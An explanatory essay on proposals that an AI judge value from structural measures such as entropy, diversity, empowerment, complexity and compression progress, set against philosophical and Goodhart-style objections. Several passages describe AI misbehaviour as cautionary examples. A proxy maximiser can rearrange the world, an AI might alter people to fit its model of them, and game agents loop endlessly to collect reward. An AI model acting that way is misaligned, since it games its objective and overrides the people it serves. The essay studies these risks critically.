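# Can an AI judge what is valuable from structure alone? Complexity, causal power and options as value-free measures

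## What would it mean to judge value from structure alone?

People who build AI systems usually specify what counts as a good result by writing a reward, listing some goods, or training the system on records of what people prefer. Some researchers and forum writers have proposed that an AI could instead measure the structure of a situation (how varied it is, how much its parts affect one another, how many possibilities remain open) and work out from those measurements which outcomes are better. The idea appeals to people in AI safety mostly as a way to avoid the difficulty of stating human values.

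Suppose an AI manages a lake beside a town and has to choose between two plans. Nobody has told it what the lake is for. For each plan, it has a forecast of how many kinds of organism will live in the lake in ten years and how common each will be. The forecast identifies the kinds only by code number. Plan A leads to four equally common kinds, and Plan B leads to eight equally common kinds. An AI that judges the plans by variety picks Plan B.

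The town could have given the AI a *value criterion*, a standard for which outcomes or things are good, such as "keep the water fit to drink". Instead, the AI had a *structural measure*, a number that anyone can compute from how a system is arranged or behaves, without stating what is good. Many proposals focus less on variety at one moment than on *generativity*, a system's capacity to create new structures or possibilities, including further sources of novelty. A lake where new species keep evolving, and some of them make habitats for others, is more generative than a lake stocked once with eight kinds of fish. Kahl lists behavioural novelty, compositional capacity and scale among the term's prevailing senses, and reserves his own term, epistemic generativity, for systems that can revise the standard they use to evaluate things.

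### Measuring structure in bits

Most of the proposed measures come from information theory, and two quantities do much of the work.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about which of several states a system is in. If state *i* has probability *p_i*, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result, and a two-headed coin has none. For an organism drawn at random from the lake, Plan A gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits and Plan B gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

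*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable tells you about another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to set a switch up or down, and the switch is wired to a lamp. If the lamp is on whenever the switch is up and off whenever it is down, seeing the lamp tells you the switch's position, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the wire is cut, the mutual information is zero. If the wiring is loose and the lamp matches the switch nine times in ten, seeing the lamp leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the switch, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

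This arithmetic doesn't depend on what the lamp is for. If we replaced the lamp with a device that gives somebody an electric shock, the answer would still be 1 bit.

### Computing a measure, trusting it and maximising it

Someone might make three different claims about a structural measure, and arguments in this area often shift between them. The *computability* claim is that an AI can calculate the measure without being told any values; such a measure is *value-agnostic*. The *tracking* claim is that the measure goes up when things get better. The *safety* claim is that a capable AI can maximize the measure without doing harm.

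In the lake forecast, Plan A's four code numbers could stand for trout, perch, pondweed and water fleas, and Plan B's eight for strains of bacteria, several of them poisonous. The AI made no error in its calculation, so computability holds. Tracking fails, at least if the town's health matters. Safety fails more badly, because an AI with a laboratory could keep breeding strains. Having 1,024 of them in equal numbers would give 10 bits and make the lake unsafe for anyone to swim in.

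A defender can reply that one odd lake proves little, and that a survey of a hundred lakes might find the more varied ones generally cleaner. Variety would then be a reasonable guide for choosing where to swim. But none of those lakes would have been engineered to score well, so tracking could hold in every observed case while safety still failed.

Variety in that survey is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one really cares about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that even if a proxy M correlates positively with a target V in some reference set of outcomes, the policy with the highest expected M need not have the highest expected V. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to diverge from its target once someone optimises it. Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them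 for control, and Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026). Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes an example from science. If universities judge researchers by how many papers they publish, researchers split their results into thin or redundant papers, and the count rises as the average quality falls.

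How bad this gets depends on the proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation stops helping, from a strong form, in which it works against the true goal. The strong form appears when the proxy's error has a heavy enough tail, meaning that extreme errors are common relative to extreme successes. The highest scores then belong mostly to cases where the proxy is badly wrong. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that stronger optimisation does not always hurt.

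*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the worry a mathematical form. It models an agent that maximises a proxy reward, and derives a lower bound on how many bits of mutual information the proxy must share with the designer's true reward for the result to stay above a safety threshold. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The second is 1 divided by the best chance a capable agent has, averaged over possible environments, of bringing about any particular outcome. This second factor is needed because the designer cannot know in advance which safe outcomes the world will allow, and so has to supply fallbacks. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.5, the best uninformed goal scores about 0.01 (including the half standard deviation the model adds to its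 average), and no single outcome has better than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, while a structural measure chosen without consulting anyone's values supplies zero.

The theorem doesn't refute the tracking claim, because it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent. (A second version allows clusters of similar outcomes to share a reward, with independence between clusters.) Under that assumption, the structure of an outcome tells you next to nothing about its worth, so the tracking claim is already false. Someone who thinks varied worlds tend to be better will reject the assumption. The theorem is more useful for estimating how much harm would follow from being wrong about tracking. A wrong goal does far more damage when the agent is good at pursuing it, which Marklund and colleagues illustrate with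 two robots. One runs on an untrained network, falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximises a reward unrelated to what anyone wants, and it may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

### Why people want a measure without values

Given all this, it may seem odd that anyone would try. The motive is that the usual alternative has serious problems too.

The plainest reason for trying is that nobody can write the values down. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, the criteria by which people rank options. Someone buying a product cares about price, safety, sustainability, looks, reliability and much else. Even if she cut the list to 24 criteria, she would have to score the product on each, decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times, and decide whether the scores can be added at all. She also relies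 on most of her values without noticing them. King Midas prized wealth and wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and the wish ruined him because it left out his desire to eat. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* raised a similar objection in engineering, that designers have to build and adjust a utility function case by case. It proposed a nearly universal substitute called *empowerment*, the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its future states.

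People also disagree about what is valuable. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between chatbot answers that leaned towards different values, such as secular or traditional ones. Opinions varied widely within every country, so giving each country its own value criterion would not resolve the disagreement. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), respondents also disagreed about the AI's own manner, with 131 asking for human likeness and 76 rejecting it.

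Values also change, and AI may help change them. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) gives an example about consent. A designer trains an assistant to get a user's explicit approval before it acts. Years later, the assistant has built up such rapport that users approve things they would once have refused. It still satisfies the definition of consent it learned, but that definition doesn't distinguish between approval given because of this rapport and approval given without it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that people ever had a settled ranking to record. People construct preferences from their reasons as they go, and sometimes have no ranking at all. For example, someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a secure life without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good.

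An AI could try to learn values from behaviour instead, but the model it learns may be wrong. Tan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a person's observed choices are equally consistent with her pursuing what she wants and with her wanting the opposite and always acting against it. Assuming that the simpler explanation is true does not settle which is true. Some errors are easier to fix. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods failed to learn the differences between people because the candidate answers were too alike, and that prompting a model for deliberately varied candidates improved the learning considerably. But small errors might compound in a long-lived, powerful system. A commenter on *questions about value lock in paternalism and empowerment* gives this as a reason for optimism about empowerment, since nobody would have to model human utility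 precisely enough to prevent long-term drift.

These are good reasons to want a value-agnostic measure, but they don't show that one works, and the critics of value specification mostly draw other conclusions. Tan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms that the people affected have negotiated for each social role. Spizzirri wants a specification that always stays open to revision, and his objection applies to any fixed formal target that an AI optimises, including a diversity score that it pursues for ever.

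### The open-ended alternative

One proposal comes close to judging value from structure alone. In *optionality approach to ethics*, a LessWrong forum user who posts as Ryo suggested that utilitarians should stop trying to maximise happiness, since nobody can define it, and instead maximise the number of choices open to humans and other beings. Ryo's later post, *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, responds to Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which proposes aligning AI by having it empower others. Drawing partly on comments under Cannell's post, Ryo worries that such an AI might immobilise people now to enlarge what they could do later, or forbid a person to live in the mountains because it is a poor use of her potential.

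Ryo starts from a bad case in which humans build a maximiser, an AI that pushes a single quantity as far as it can, and asks which quantity would do the least harm. The *Reaction* post's answer is the "diversity of states in the universe", counted over the universe's whole past and future. This diversity has two components.

One possible measure is qualitative difference. Ryo imagines a space of all possible states in which more dissimilar states are further apart, so black is further from white than from grey, and a cat is closer to a dog than to a chair. The string 0123456789 is more diverse than 1010101010. Entropy ranks the strings the same way (about 3.3 bits per digit against 1), but it would be the same for three shades of grey as for a cat, a chair and a thunderstorm, so Ryo needs the distances.

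The other ingredient is causal power, meaning the number of qualitatively different changes a system causes outside itself. A rockfall may move more earth than a beaver, but the beaver's dam changes the current, the plants, the fish and the birds, so by this measure the beaver has more causal power.

Ryo expects a far-sighted maximiser of this quantity to behave gently. It would have no reason to fill the universe with paperclips, because they are all alike. It would protect ecosystems because they produce new kinds of things, and it would weigh the states each action would destroy as well as those it would create. It would have to wait for some forms to arise, because the process that makes them has no shortcut. It also could not be sure that a hermit in the mountains was wasting her life, so it would leave her some freedom. Ryo builds further goals on diversity, from most to least fundamental: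 optionality, synergy within ecosystems, the empowerment of others, and more local guides such as research on happiness. When goals conflict, the more fundamental one takes priority.

A commenter on the post argues that long-run human utility converges on empowerment anyway, and that the short-run part is easy to learn. Ryo replies that any model of people is less detailed than the people themselves. An AI that maximises human utility through such a model could drift further from people as it changes the world, and might find it useful to alter them until they fit the model. Aiming at something outside people is meant to remove that incentive, but it is unclear whether it does, since altered people are also new states.

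The proposal remains a sketch in forum posts, with no experiment and no formula that combines its two ingredients. Ryo says there are ideas for calculating optionality but "not full clarity yet". The proposal also needs a source for the judgement that cats resemble dogs more than chairs.

Ryo also limits the pursuit of diversity. The wider view, which Ryo calls open-ended ethics, includes conditions meant to prevent a frantic transformation of everything in search of new possibilities. Existing phenomena take priority over potential ones. The AI should act less forcefully the more uncertain it is. Things the AI has not influenced count for more than things it has. Change at the normal rate, meaning the rate without intervention, is better than change at an abnormal one. The AI should take more care wherever there is conscious experience.

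Such conditions are needed because maximising diversity alone would be dangerous, but they are not purely structural. An AI could measure most of what they mention, such as how fast a forest normally changes or which objects the AI has already affected. But measuring the forest can't show that its normal rate of change is the better one, and a natural rate can be harmful, as with the spread of smallpox. The condition about experience is even less structural, because the instruction to take more care of conscious things is a value criterion, even if some future theory lets an AI detect consciousness from the arrangement of a brain. The earlier post also relied on a value criterion when it counted only "meaningfully different" choices and excluded options such as a cheap kit for building nuclear weapons at home.

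Ryo has a reply, at least about experience. Valuing diversity alone would seem to count a new kind of pain as a gain, and Ryo agrees that a varied universe of tortured creatures is obviously worse than one where they live well. But Ryo suggests that suffering may turn out to be inversely proportional to open-endedness, because a creature in distress, or in endless bliss, has fewer actions open to it. If that were right, a separate concern for experience would be redundant. This is an empirical conjecture, and Ryo offers no measurements to support it.

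## Can facts about structure settle what is good?

Measurements could confirm Ryo's conjecture about suffering. But even if they showed that varied worlds were always happy, it would still be unclear whether variety made those worlds good or merely accompanied the happiness. Philosophers argued about whether structure could make a thing good long before anyone suggested building the idea into an AI.

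### Leibniz, Spencer and Nozick

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz proposed a standard for comparing whole worlds in *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686, 2004 translation). He wrote that God chose the order that is "at once simplest in general rules and richest in phenomena". Order alone would not set a world apart, since some formula fits any scatter of dots on a page. For ten random dots, the formula might be a polynomial with ten coefficients, which is hardly shorter than a list of the dots, while the rule y = x² can generate a million points. Leibniz measures simplicity by how few separate decrees a world requires, and richness by what those decrees produce. He says the two should be balanced, as a builder balances money against the size and beauty of a house, but he doesn't say how much added richness would justify another decree.

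Leibniz supports this partly with an argument against Descartes. If things were good only because God chose them, God would deserve equal praise for doing the opposite. Leibniz concludes that a thing's excellence must be visible in the thing itself. This is close to the idea that one can judge value from structure. But he takes his particular standard, simple means and rich effects, from the way a wise maker works. For someone who doubts that the world had a maker, this shows that a world with simple laws is economical, but doesn't yet show that it is good.

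Leibniz also says in the same work that the happiness of minds is God's principal aim, as far as the general harmony allows. Scholars disagree about how this fits with the rest of his view. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil* lists three standards that they have attributed to him: the happiness or virtue of rational beings, the fullest range of beings that mirror God's perfections, and variety under simple laws. The choice of standard matters a great deal when something terrible happens. By the third, a miracle that stopped a bombing would complicate the laws of nature, so the world might be worse without the bombing. The current entry describes an earlier defence by Leibniz, that sin is like a dissonant chord that makes the whole piece more beautiful once it resolves. A victim could accept all of Leibniz's claims about laws and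 harmony and still deny that what happened made the world better.

Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher, turned a similar idea into a law of history. In *Progress: Its Law and Cause* (1857), he complained that people judge progress by its effect on human happiness, and proposed to study the changes themselves, apart from human interests. He thought they all went from the homogeneous to the heterogeneous, that is, from similar parts to different ones. An egg becomes an animal with distinct organs, and a tribe in which every man hunts, fights and makes his own tools becomes a nation of specialised trades. Spencer argued that this happens because every cause has more than one effect, so differences multiply.

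These examples support at most a claim about what tends to happen, and Spencer later had to amend even that. In *First Principles* he added that the parts must also become more definite and better integrated, because disease can also make a body more heterogeneous. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he judged conduct by its surplus of pleasure over pain, and argued that more evolved conduct yields a larger surplus.

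Robert Nozick made the most direct claim of the three. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he proposed that a thing's intrinsic value, the value it has apart from anything it leads to, is its degree of organic unity. This increases with how diverse the thing's material is and how tightly that material is unified. A good painting has both diversity and unity, whereas a box of odds and ends lacks unity and a row of identical tiles has little diversity. Nozick argued that this account fits many judgements people already make. Critics praise works of art in these terms, and the common ranking of stones, plants, animals and persons roughly follows how much diversity each one integrates.

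That support is limited because organic unity doesn't always match what people value. A secret police force with many specialised branches that work closely together has more organic unity than a muddled one, but most people would prefer the muddled one. A defender can answer that the efficient force breaks up the unity of its victims' lives, so society as a whole has less of it. To check this, someone would have to add up organic unity across a society, and Nozick gave no formula for that.

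### Hume, Moore and Huxley

David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality describe what is the case and then, without explanation, begin to say what ought to be. As an argument against structural accounts, his observation runs:

1. A report of an outcome's structure states only what is the case.
2. Statements about what is the case never logically entail what anyone ought to do.
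3. So a report of structure never entails that anyone ought to bring the outcome about.

The forecast for the lake is only that Plan B leads to more variety. To conclude that the AI ought to pick Plan B, we also need the premise that it ought to pick the more varied lake, which is a value criterion. There are odd exceptions to the rule that an "ought" conclusion needs an "ought" premise. The logician Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. But the inference would be just as valid with any other clause in place of the one about New Zealanders, and its conclusion gives nobody a reason to act.

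G. E. Moore's open question argument, from *Principia Ethica* (1903), is about what "good" means. If "good" meant "varied", asking whether a varied thing is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people who understand both words can sensibly ask it, so the words differ in meaning. Moore thought the same held for every natural property, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property. He criticized Spencer for treating "more evolved" and "better" as interchangeable. Moore still thought structure could matter to value. He held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody saw either.

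T. H. Huxley, the biologist who championed Darwin, attacked evolutionary ethics in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). He argued that evolution produced both our kind impulses and our cruel ones, so the fact that an impulse evolved is no reason to prefer it. He also warned that "fittest" sounds like "best", though if our hemisphere cooled, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic algae. His point also applies to generativity, since evolution generates parasites as well as hosts, and each new kind of parasite adds to the variety.

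### Could goodness be like H2O?

Moral naturalists, who think goodness is part of the natural world, can accept that "good" and "varied" differ in meaning, because words with different meanings can refer to the same thing. People knew what "water" meant long before they knew what water was made of. Someone who had just heard of hydrogen and oxygen could sensibly have asked whether water was really H2O, even though it was. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam drew attention to such identities in the 1970s, and naturalists such as Richard Boyd applied the lesson to ethics. The reply also avoids Hume's objection, because "the glass holds water" does not logically entail "the glass holds H2O" either.

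This is a good answer to Moore, but it shows only that such an identity is possible. To show that goodness actually is some structural property, someone would have to follow the chemists, who started from samples that everyone agreed were water, such as rain and rivers. The samples for goodness would be cases that nearly everyone agrees about, such as relieving a child's pain or torturing an animal for fun. Because an identity has no exceptions, the property would have to sort both these and unfamiliar cases correctly, including worlds that somebody had engineered to score well. It would also have to explain why friendship is good and pain is bad, as H2O explains why water boils and dissolves salt, and do so better than rivals that usually accompany it, such as health.

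This research would begin with value judgements, because the agreed samples are value judgements. If it succeeded, an AI could then compute the property from structure alone. The computability claim could therefore hold for the finished formula, even though people would have relied on their values to find it.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a further difficulty in the 1990s. If people on another planet use "water" for a different liquid, they don't contradict us when they say that water isn't H2O. But if their use of "good" tracked obedience to certain rules and ours tracked welfare, they would still seem to disagree with us about how to live. If so, finding the property that guides our use of the word would not settle who is right.

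Nobody has yet discovered what goodness is. Boyd proposed that it is a cluster of things that meet human needs, including friendship and control over one's life, so his proposal was not a measure of structure alone. In a forum *Dialogue* about whether there is a "natural abstraction" of Good (a concept that many different learners would form because it summarises the world well), one participant argues that neither humans nor language models have found one. The participant suggests a practical test. If we had discovered goodness, we should be able to say which constitutions are strictly better, or what someone with power over everyone else should do.

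### Two worlds with the same score

A simpler test can rule out many candidates. Imagine two worlds whose inhabitants can have eight kinds of experience, four pleasant and four painful. In the first world, each pleasant kind fills 22.5% of all moments and each painful kind 2.5%. In the second, each pleasant kind fills 2.5% and each painful kind 22.5%, so 90% of moments are painful. Both worlds have an entropy of about 2.47 bits, because entropy depends only on the eight percentages and not on which experience each belongs to.

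A measure that takes account of time has the same problem. Suppose a table gives the chance that one experience follows another in the first world, and the second world uses the same table with the pleasant and painful labels swapped. One moment then gives exactly as much information about the next in both worlds.

If goodness were identical to either measure, the two worlds would be equally good. They plainly aren't, so goodness is not identical to either one. To reject this conclusion, someone would have to hold that a world mostly in pain is as good as one mostly free of it. An AI that maximised entropy would also make the first world worse. Entropy peaks at 3 bits, when all eight experiences are equally common, so the AI would raise the share of painful moments from 10% to 50%.

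A defender can fairly object that pain is more than a label, since it takes over attention and changes what a creature does. A finer measure that included what happens inside brains might therefore distinguish the worlds. Many philosophers think that experience depends entirely on physical organisation, and if so, two worlds alike in every structural detail could not differ in suffering. The comparison therefore leaves open whether a world's complete structure fixes its value, but it is evidence against relying on summary numbers, which discard most of that structure. A defender could choose a number that keeps the right details, but would have to know that suffering is bad to identify them.

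### Complexity and fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that any short formula would pass such tests. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* sets out his view that an AI would need a large amount of information about what to pursue if it had to act well without consulting people further. Part of the evidence is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. None of them seems to reduce to the others.

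Even a single value is hard to specify. An AI asked for worthwhile happiness might propose a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. If corrected, it might propose a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre and, after another correction, a human in a simulation whose friends are hallucinations. Each correction adds a fact that the AI could not have deduced from the earlier ones.

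The wiki also gives a counting argument. Most strings of data have no shorter description, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. The wiki says that fewer than one 1,000-byte string in 1,024 can shrink to 990 bytes, and the true figure is far lower, about one in 10²⁴. But this counts against structural measures only if human values resemble a random string. Newton's laws compress centuries of planetary positions into a few lines, and values that came from evolution and culture might have hidden regularities too. The record of failed reductions is better evidence against structural measures. The wiki counts among these failures Jeremy Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure and Jürgen Schmidhuber's reduction of it to the compression of sensory information.

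Yudkowsky adds that value is *fragile*. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification of value might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it, for instance because the missing bytes were the ones that require somebody to be conscious. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that the best formal support for this is an extreme version of Goodhart's law, in which the outcome that scores highest on a slightly wrong standard may be no better than a random outcome when judged by the right standard.

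Carlsmith is not sure how much small differences in values matter. People's values differ too, and if every small difference were ruinous, most people would be as dangerous to one another as a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. He thinks many humans would do much better than such a machine. But his doubt does little to support structural measures. Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, which gives some reason to expect their values to overlap, and there is no comparable reason to expect an entropy formula to overlap with those values.

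### Would a more intelligent AI find the answer?

We could perhaps leave the problem to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if it would discover any structural fact that settles what is good and then act on it. The *orthogonality thesis* is the usual reason for doubting that it would act on such a fact. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a particular island. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

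Bostrom draws support from another of Hume's ideas, that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but his argument does not rely on it. Even if moral beliefs could motivate by themselves, an AI might have a stronger desire that overrode them, or might become very intelligent without forming those beliefs. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an expert planner.

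Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines an argument that a superintelligence would have to be moral. Its premises are that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without some motivation to do it. Dung answers that the last premise concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If an AI says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the premise implies only that its judgement was not sincere.

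He also notes that researchers can already train systems to excel at earning almost any reward, including game-playing systems that circle forever to collect points. Dung leaves open whether the broad abilities of a superintelligence could also come from almost any reward. A forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, criticizes people for moving from the claim that an intelligent AI with bad goals is possible to the much stronger claim that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated. The thesis as Bostrom states it does not establish how likely such an AI is.

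The opposing view is that intelligence itself leads an agent towards good values. *The Superwisdom Thesis* holds that telling better from worse is part of intelligence. One reader replied that a superintelligence could recognise elegance even if elegance did not make anything valuable.

*ASI motives and the ontonormative goods (re IABIED's core argument)*, a LessWrong post of May 2026, gives a fuller argument. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence's motives would be alien to us. The post claims that a superintelligence would have to value the true, the beautiful and the good. It would need truth to act effectively, and beauty because elegant ideas are simpler and apply more widely. It would value the good because an agent that keeps itself going must treat some things as good for it, and this concern would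 grow into a general concept that shapes all its thinking.

The argument about truth is persuasive, but it supports truth only as a means, since even a paperclip maximiser needs accurate beliefs. The argument about goodness does not show that what is "good for the AI" is also "good". The author says that human goodness also began as instrumental but became more than that, and cites people's concern for animals and the environment as they gain power over their basic needs. That may be true of humans, but it does not show that any sufficiently intelligent agent would develop the same way. A commenter asked why the AI would not find more beauty in spirals than in people. The author admits that none of the reasoning is deductive and does not claim that outcomes would be good for humans.

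*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, predicts that agents' goals will converge, though not on morality. It argues that competition favours agents whose goals involve greater intelligence, more options and better models of the world. An agent devoted to paperclips would have to keep translating that goal into the terms of each new theory of physics, and rivals that didn't have to might beat it. A commenter objects that ants do very well without much intelligence. If the post's argument is right, advanced AIs might come to pursue something like the structural measures even if nobody told them to. But Huxley's argument would still apply, since winning a competition does not make a goal good.

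### Adding dignity to novelty

A 2026 position paper on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes a generative ethic for AI that accepts most of these objections. Its author agrees that understanding suffering does not make an AI care about it, and wants developers to plant values deliberately. The first of these values is novelty. Each conscious being has a history that no other shares, and produces things that no other process would. An AI that valued novelty would therefore lose something irreplaceable if it killed people or made them all alike.

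The author then concedes that this is not enough. An AI that valued people for their output could keep them as a laboratory keeps cultures. It would not object to an artist's misery as long as the work was brilliant, and it could discard anyone whose output fell. So the author adds dignity as a second principle. The AI must not control people until they become predictable, deceive them for its own purposes, or treat them as disposable when they stop producing anything new.

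These refusals would deal with the laboratory case, but they are value criteria. The author tries to give them a structural basis in irreversibility, arguing that domination, deception and disposal permanently close off futures. But irreversibility matches the refusals only loosely. An AI could deceive someone for a week and then tell her the truth, and most people would welcome the permanent eradication of a parasite that blinds children. The author also grants that irreversibility gives an AI no reason to act unless its training has already made it care about the future.

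## Can complexity or novelty pick out what is valuable?

The generative ethic needed dignity as a second principle because an AI that valued only novelty might keep people only for what they produce. Its definition of novelty is loose, though, and a stricter one might make the second principle less necessary. Computer scientists have several definitions of complexity and novelty, some designed so that random noise scores low while proofs, poems and organisms score high.

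### Three strings of a thousand bits

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then halts. We can compare three strings of 1,000 bits each.

A program that prints 0 a thousand times produces the string of 1,000 zeros, and a compact programming language can express it in a few dozen bits. A record of 1,000 coin tosses almost never has a usable pattern, so the program has to contain the whole record, and the complexity is about 1,000 bits. The last string is an English sentence of 125 characters, stored at 8 bits each. Some letters are much more common than others, so a program that gives the common ones short codes can store the sentence in roughly 500 bits, plus a table of the codes. The exact figures depend on the programming language.

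Neither maximising nor minimising complexity picks out what is valuable. An AI that maximised complexity would fill its memory with the results of coin tosses, and one that minimised it would fill its memory with zeros. Aiming for the middle is no better, since 500 coin tosses followed by 500 zeros have a middling complexity of about 500 bits. Complexity also doesn't separate helpful text from harmful text, because a soup recipe and a blackmail threat of the same length have about the same complexity.

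No AI could calculate the measure reliably anyway. Suppose a program could work out the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order until it found one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. But this program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would have to be below a million bits too, which is a contradiction. In practice, people use file compressors, which give only an upper limit. A forum post called *complexity based moral values* concedes that the measure is uncomputable and that noise scores high on it. Its example is a set of encrypted volumes of Shakespeare. They contain all the plays, but a compressor would score them as noise because nobody could distinguish them from random numbers in practice.

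### Depth and function

In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed to fix this by counting time instead of length. The *logical depth* of a string is roughly how long its shortest program takes to run. (Bennett also allowed slightly longer programs, so that saving a single bit could not change the depth drastically.) The zeros are shallow because their program runs quickly, and so are the coin tosses, because their program only has to print stored data. Bennett's example of something deeper was an almanac with the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. It contains no more information than the laws of motion and a starting position, but it saves its owner a long calculation. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe an object as deep if shorter descriptions of it keep turning up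 even after a very large amount of computing.

Bennett thought the value of a message lay in this saved work, which fits almanacs and proofs well. But suppose a computer runs a number through a standard scrambling function a trillion times and records every millionth result. A short program can produce the resulting table, but as far as anyone knows there is no shortcut for computing it. The table is therefore very deep, yet nobody has a use for it. The smallpox virus is presumably deep too, since its genome came out of a long history of evolution. Conversely, a one-bit test result showing that a patient's tumour is benign is valuable to her but has almost no depth. A defender could count only the depth that an object owes to human history, but that would mean stipulating that humanity is what matters.

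*Functional information*, a measure from biology that Jack Szostak introduced in 2003, comes closer to measuring usefulness. It is −log₂ of the fraction of possible configurations that perform a given function well enough. For example, RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, has four kinds of unit, so a strand ten units long has 4¹⁰ possible sequences, about a million. If 1,024 of them can bind to a certain vitamin, the fraction is 1 in 1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. If only one sequence can do it, the functional information is 20 bits.

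Functional information can't be calculated until someone specifies a function. Suppose that one of the 1,024 sequences that bind the vitamin is also the only sequence that blocks a nerve signal. That sequence has 10 bits of functional information as a vitamin carrier and 20 bits as a poison. In 2023, Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed that functional information grows wherever a system generates many configurations and selection acts on them. Natural selection would then determine the function, such as survival, but Huxley pointed out that what survives need not be good.

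### Rewarding an agent for understanding more

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, moved the measurement from the object to the observer. In his theory, the important question is whether an observer is getting better at describing what it has seen. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives a recipe for a curious machine:

1. The agent stores its whole history of actions and observations.
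2. A part of the agent, the compressor, keeps looking for regularities that let it describe this history in fewer bits.
3. Whenever the compressor finds a shorter description, the agent receives a reward in proportion to the number of bits saved. This saving is *compression progress*.
4. A learning algorithm chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward of this kind.

Suppose an agent has recorded the height of the tide 1,000 times, at 9 bits a reading, so its history takes 9,000 bits. It then discovers that the tides follow the moon. A formula for this takes 1,000 bits, and the remaining errors take 5 bits a reading, so the history now takes 6,000 bits. The reward is 9,000 − 6,000 = 3,000 bits. The formula has to count towards the total, because otherwise the agent could put all the readings inside the "formula" and claim there was nothing left to describe.

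The old and new compressors also have to be compared on the same data. If the agent took another 500 readings while it was working on the formula, the longer history would take 13,500 bits with the old compressor and 8,500 with the new one, for a reward of 5,000. Comparing the original 9,000 bits with the new 8,500 would give a reward of only 500, so the agent would lose reward by making observations.

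Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting for as long as the description is getting shorter. A listener has nothing left to learn from a song she has just heard ten times in a row, while a song in a completely unfamiliar style seems arbitrary to her. The most rewarding song lies somewhere between, at a point that depends on the listener. People who have studied Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more than people who haven't. The law of gravity brought a great deal of compression progress, because it shortens the description of every falling apple anyone has seen. Schmidhuber explains jokes and paintings in the same way, as well as his own grin while he was learning to juggle.

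Most of this evidence is anecdotal, though the paper cites 2005 work by Baldi and Itti, who found that a related measure explained some patterns of human visual attention better than earlier approaches. It also proposes testing the idea directly by asking people who are learning a pattern whether their enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest and disappears when the improvement stops.

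### The noisy television

Compression progress fixes a fault in Schmidhuber's earlier design. In 1990, he rewarded agents for prediction error, assuming that a large error meant there was something to learn. If such an agent watches a television that shows static, with 100 pixels that turn black or white at random, it will keep getting about half of the pixels wrong and earning about 50 points a frame. It will earn less almost anywhere else, because it can learn to predict other things. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze in 2018, an agent rewarded for prediction error took much longer to learn to reach the goal.

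Under the newer rule, watching static gives an agent no reward, because a frame takes 100 bits to describe both before and after an hour of watching. A dark room gives no reward once the agent has learned that it is dark. The rule also keeps an agent from pursuing patterns that are real but too difficult for it, since these produce large errors and no improvement.

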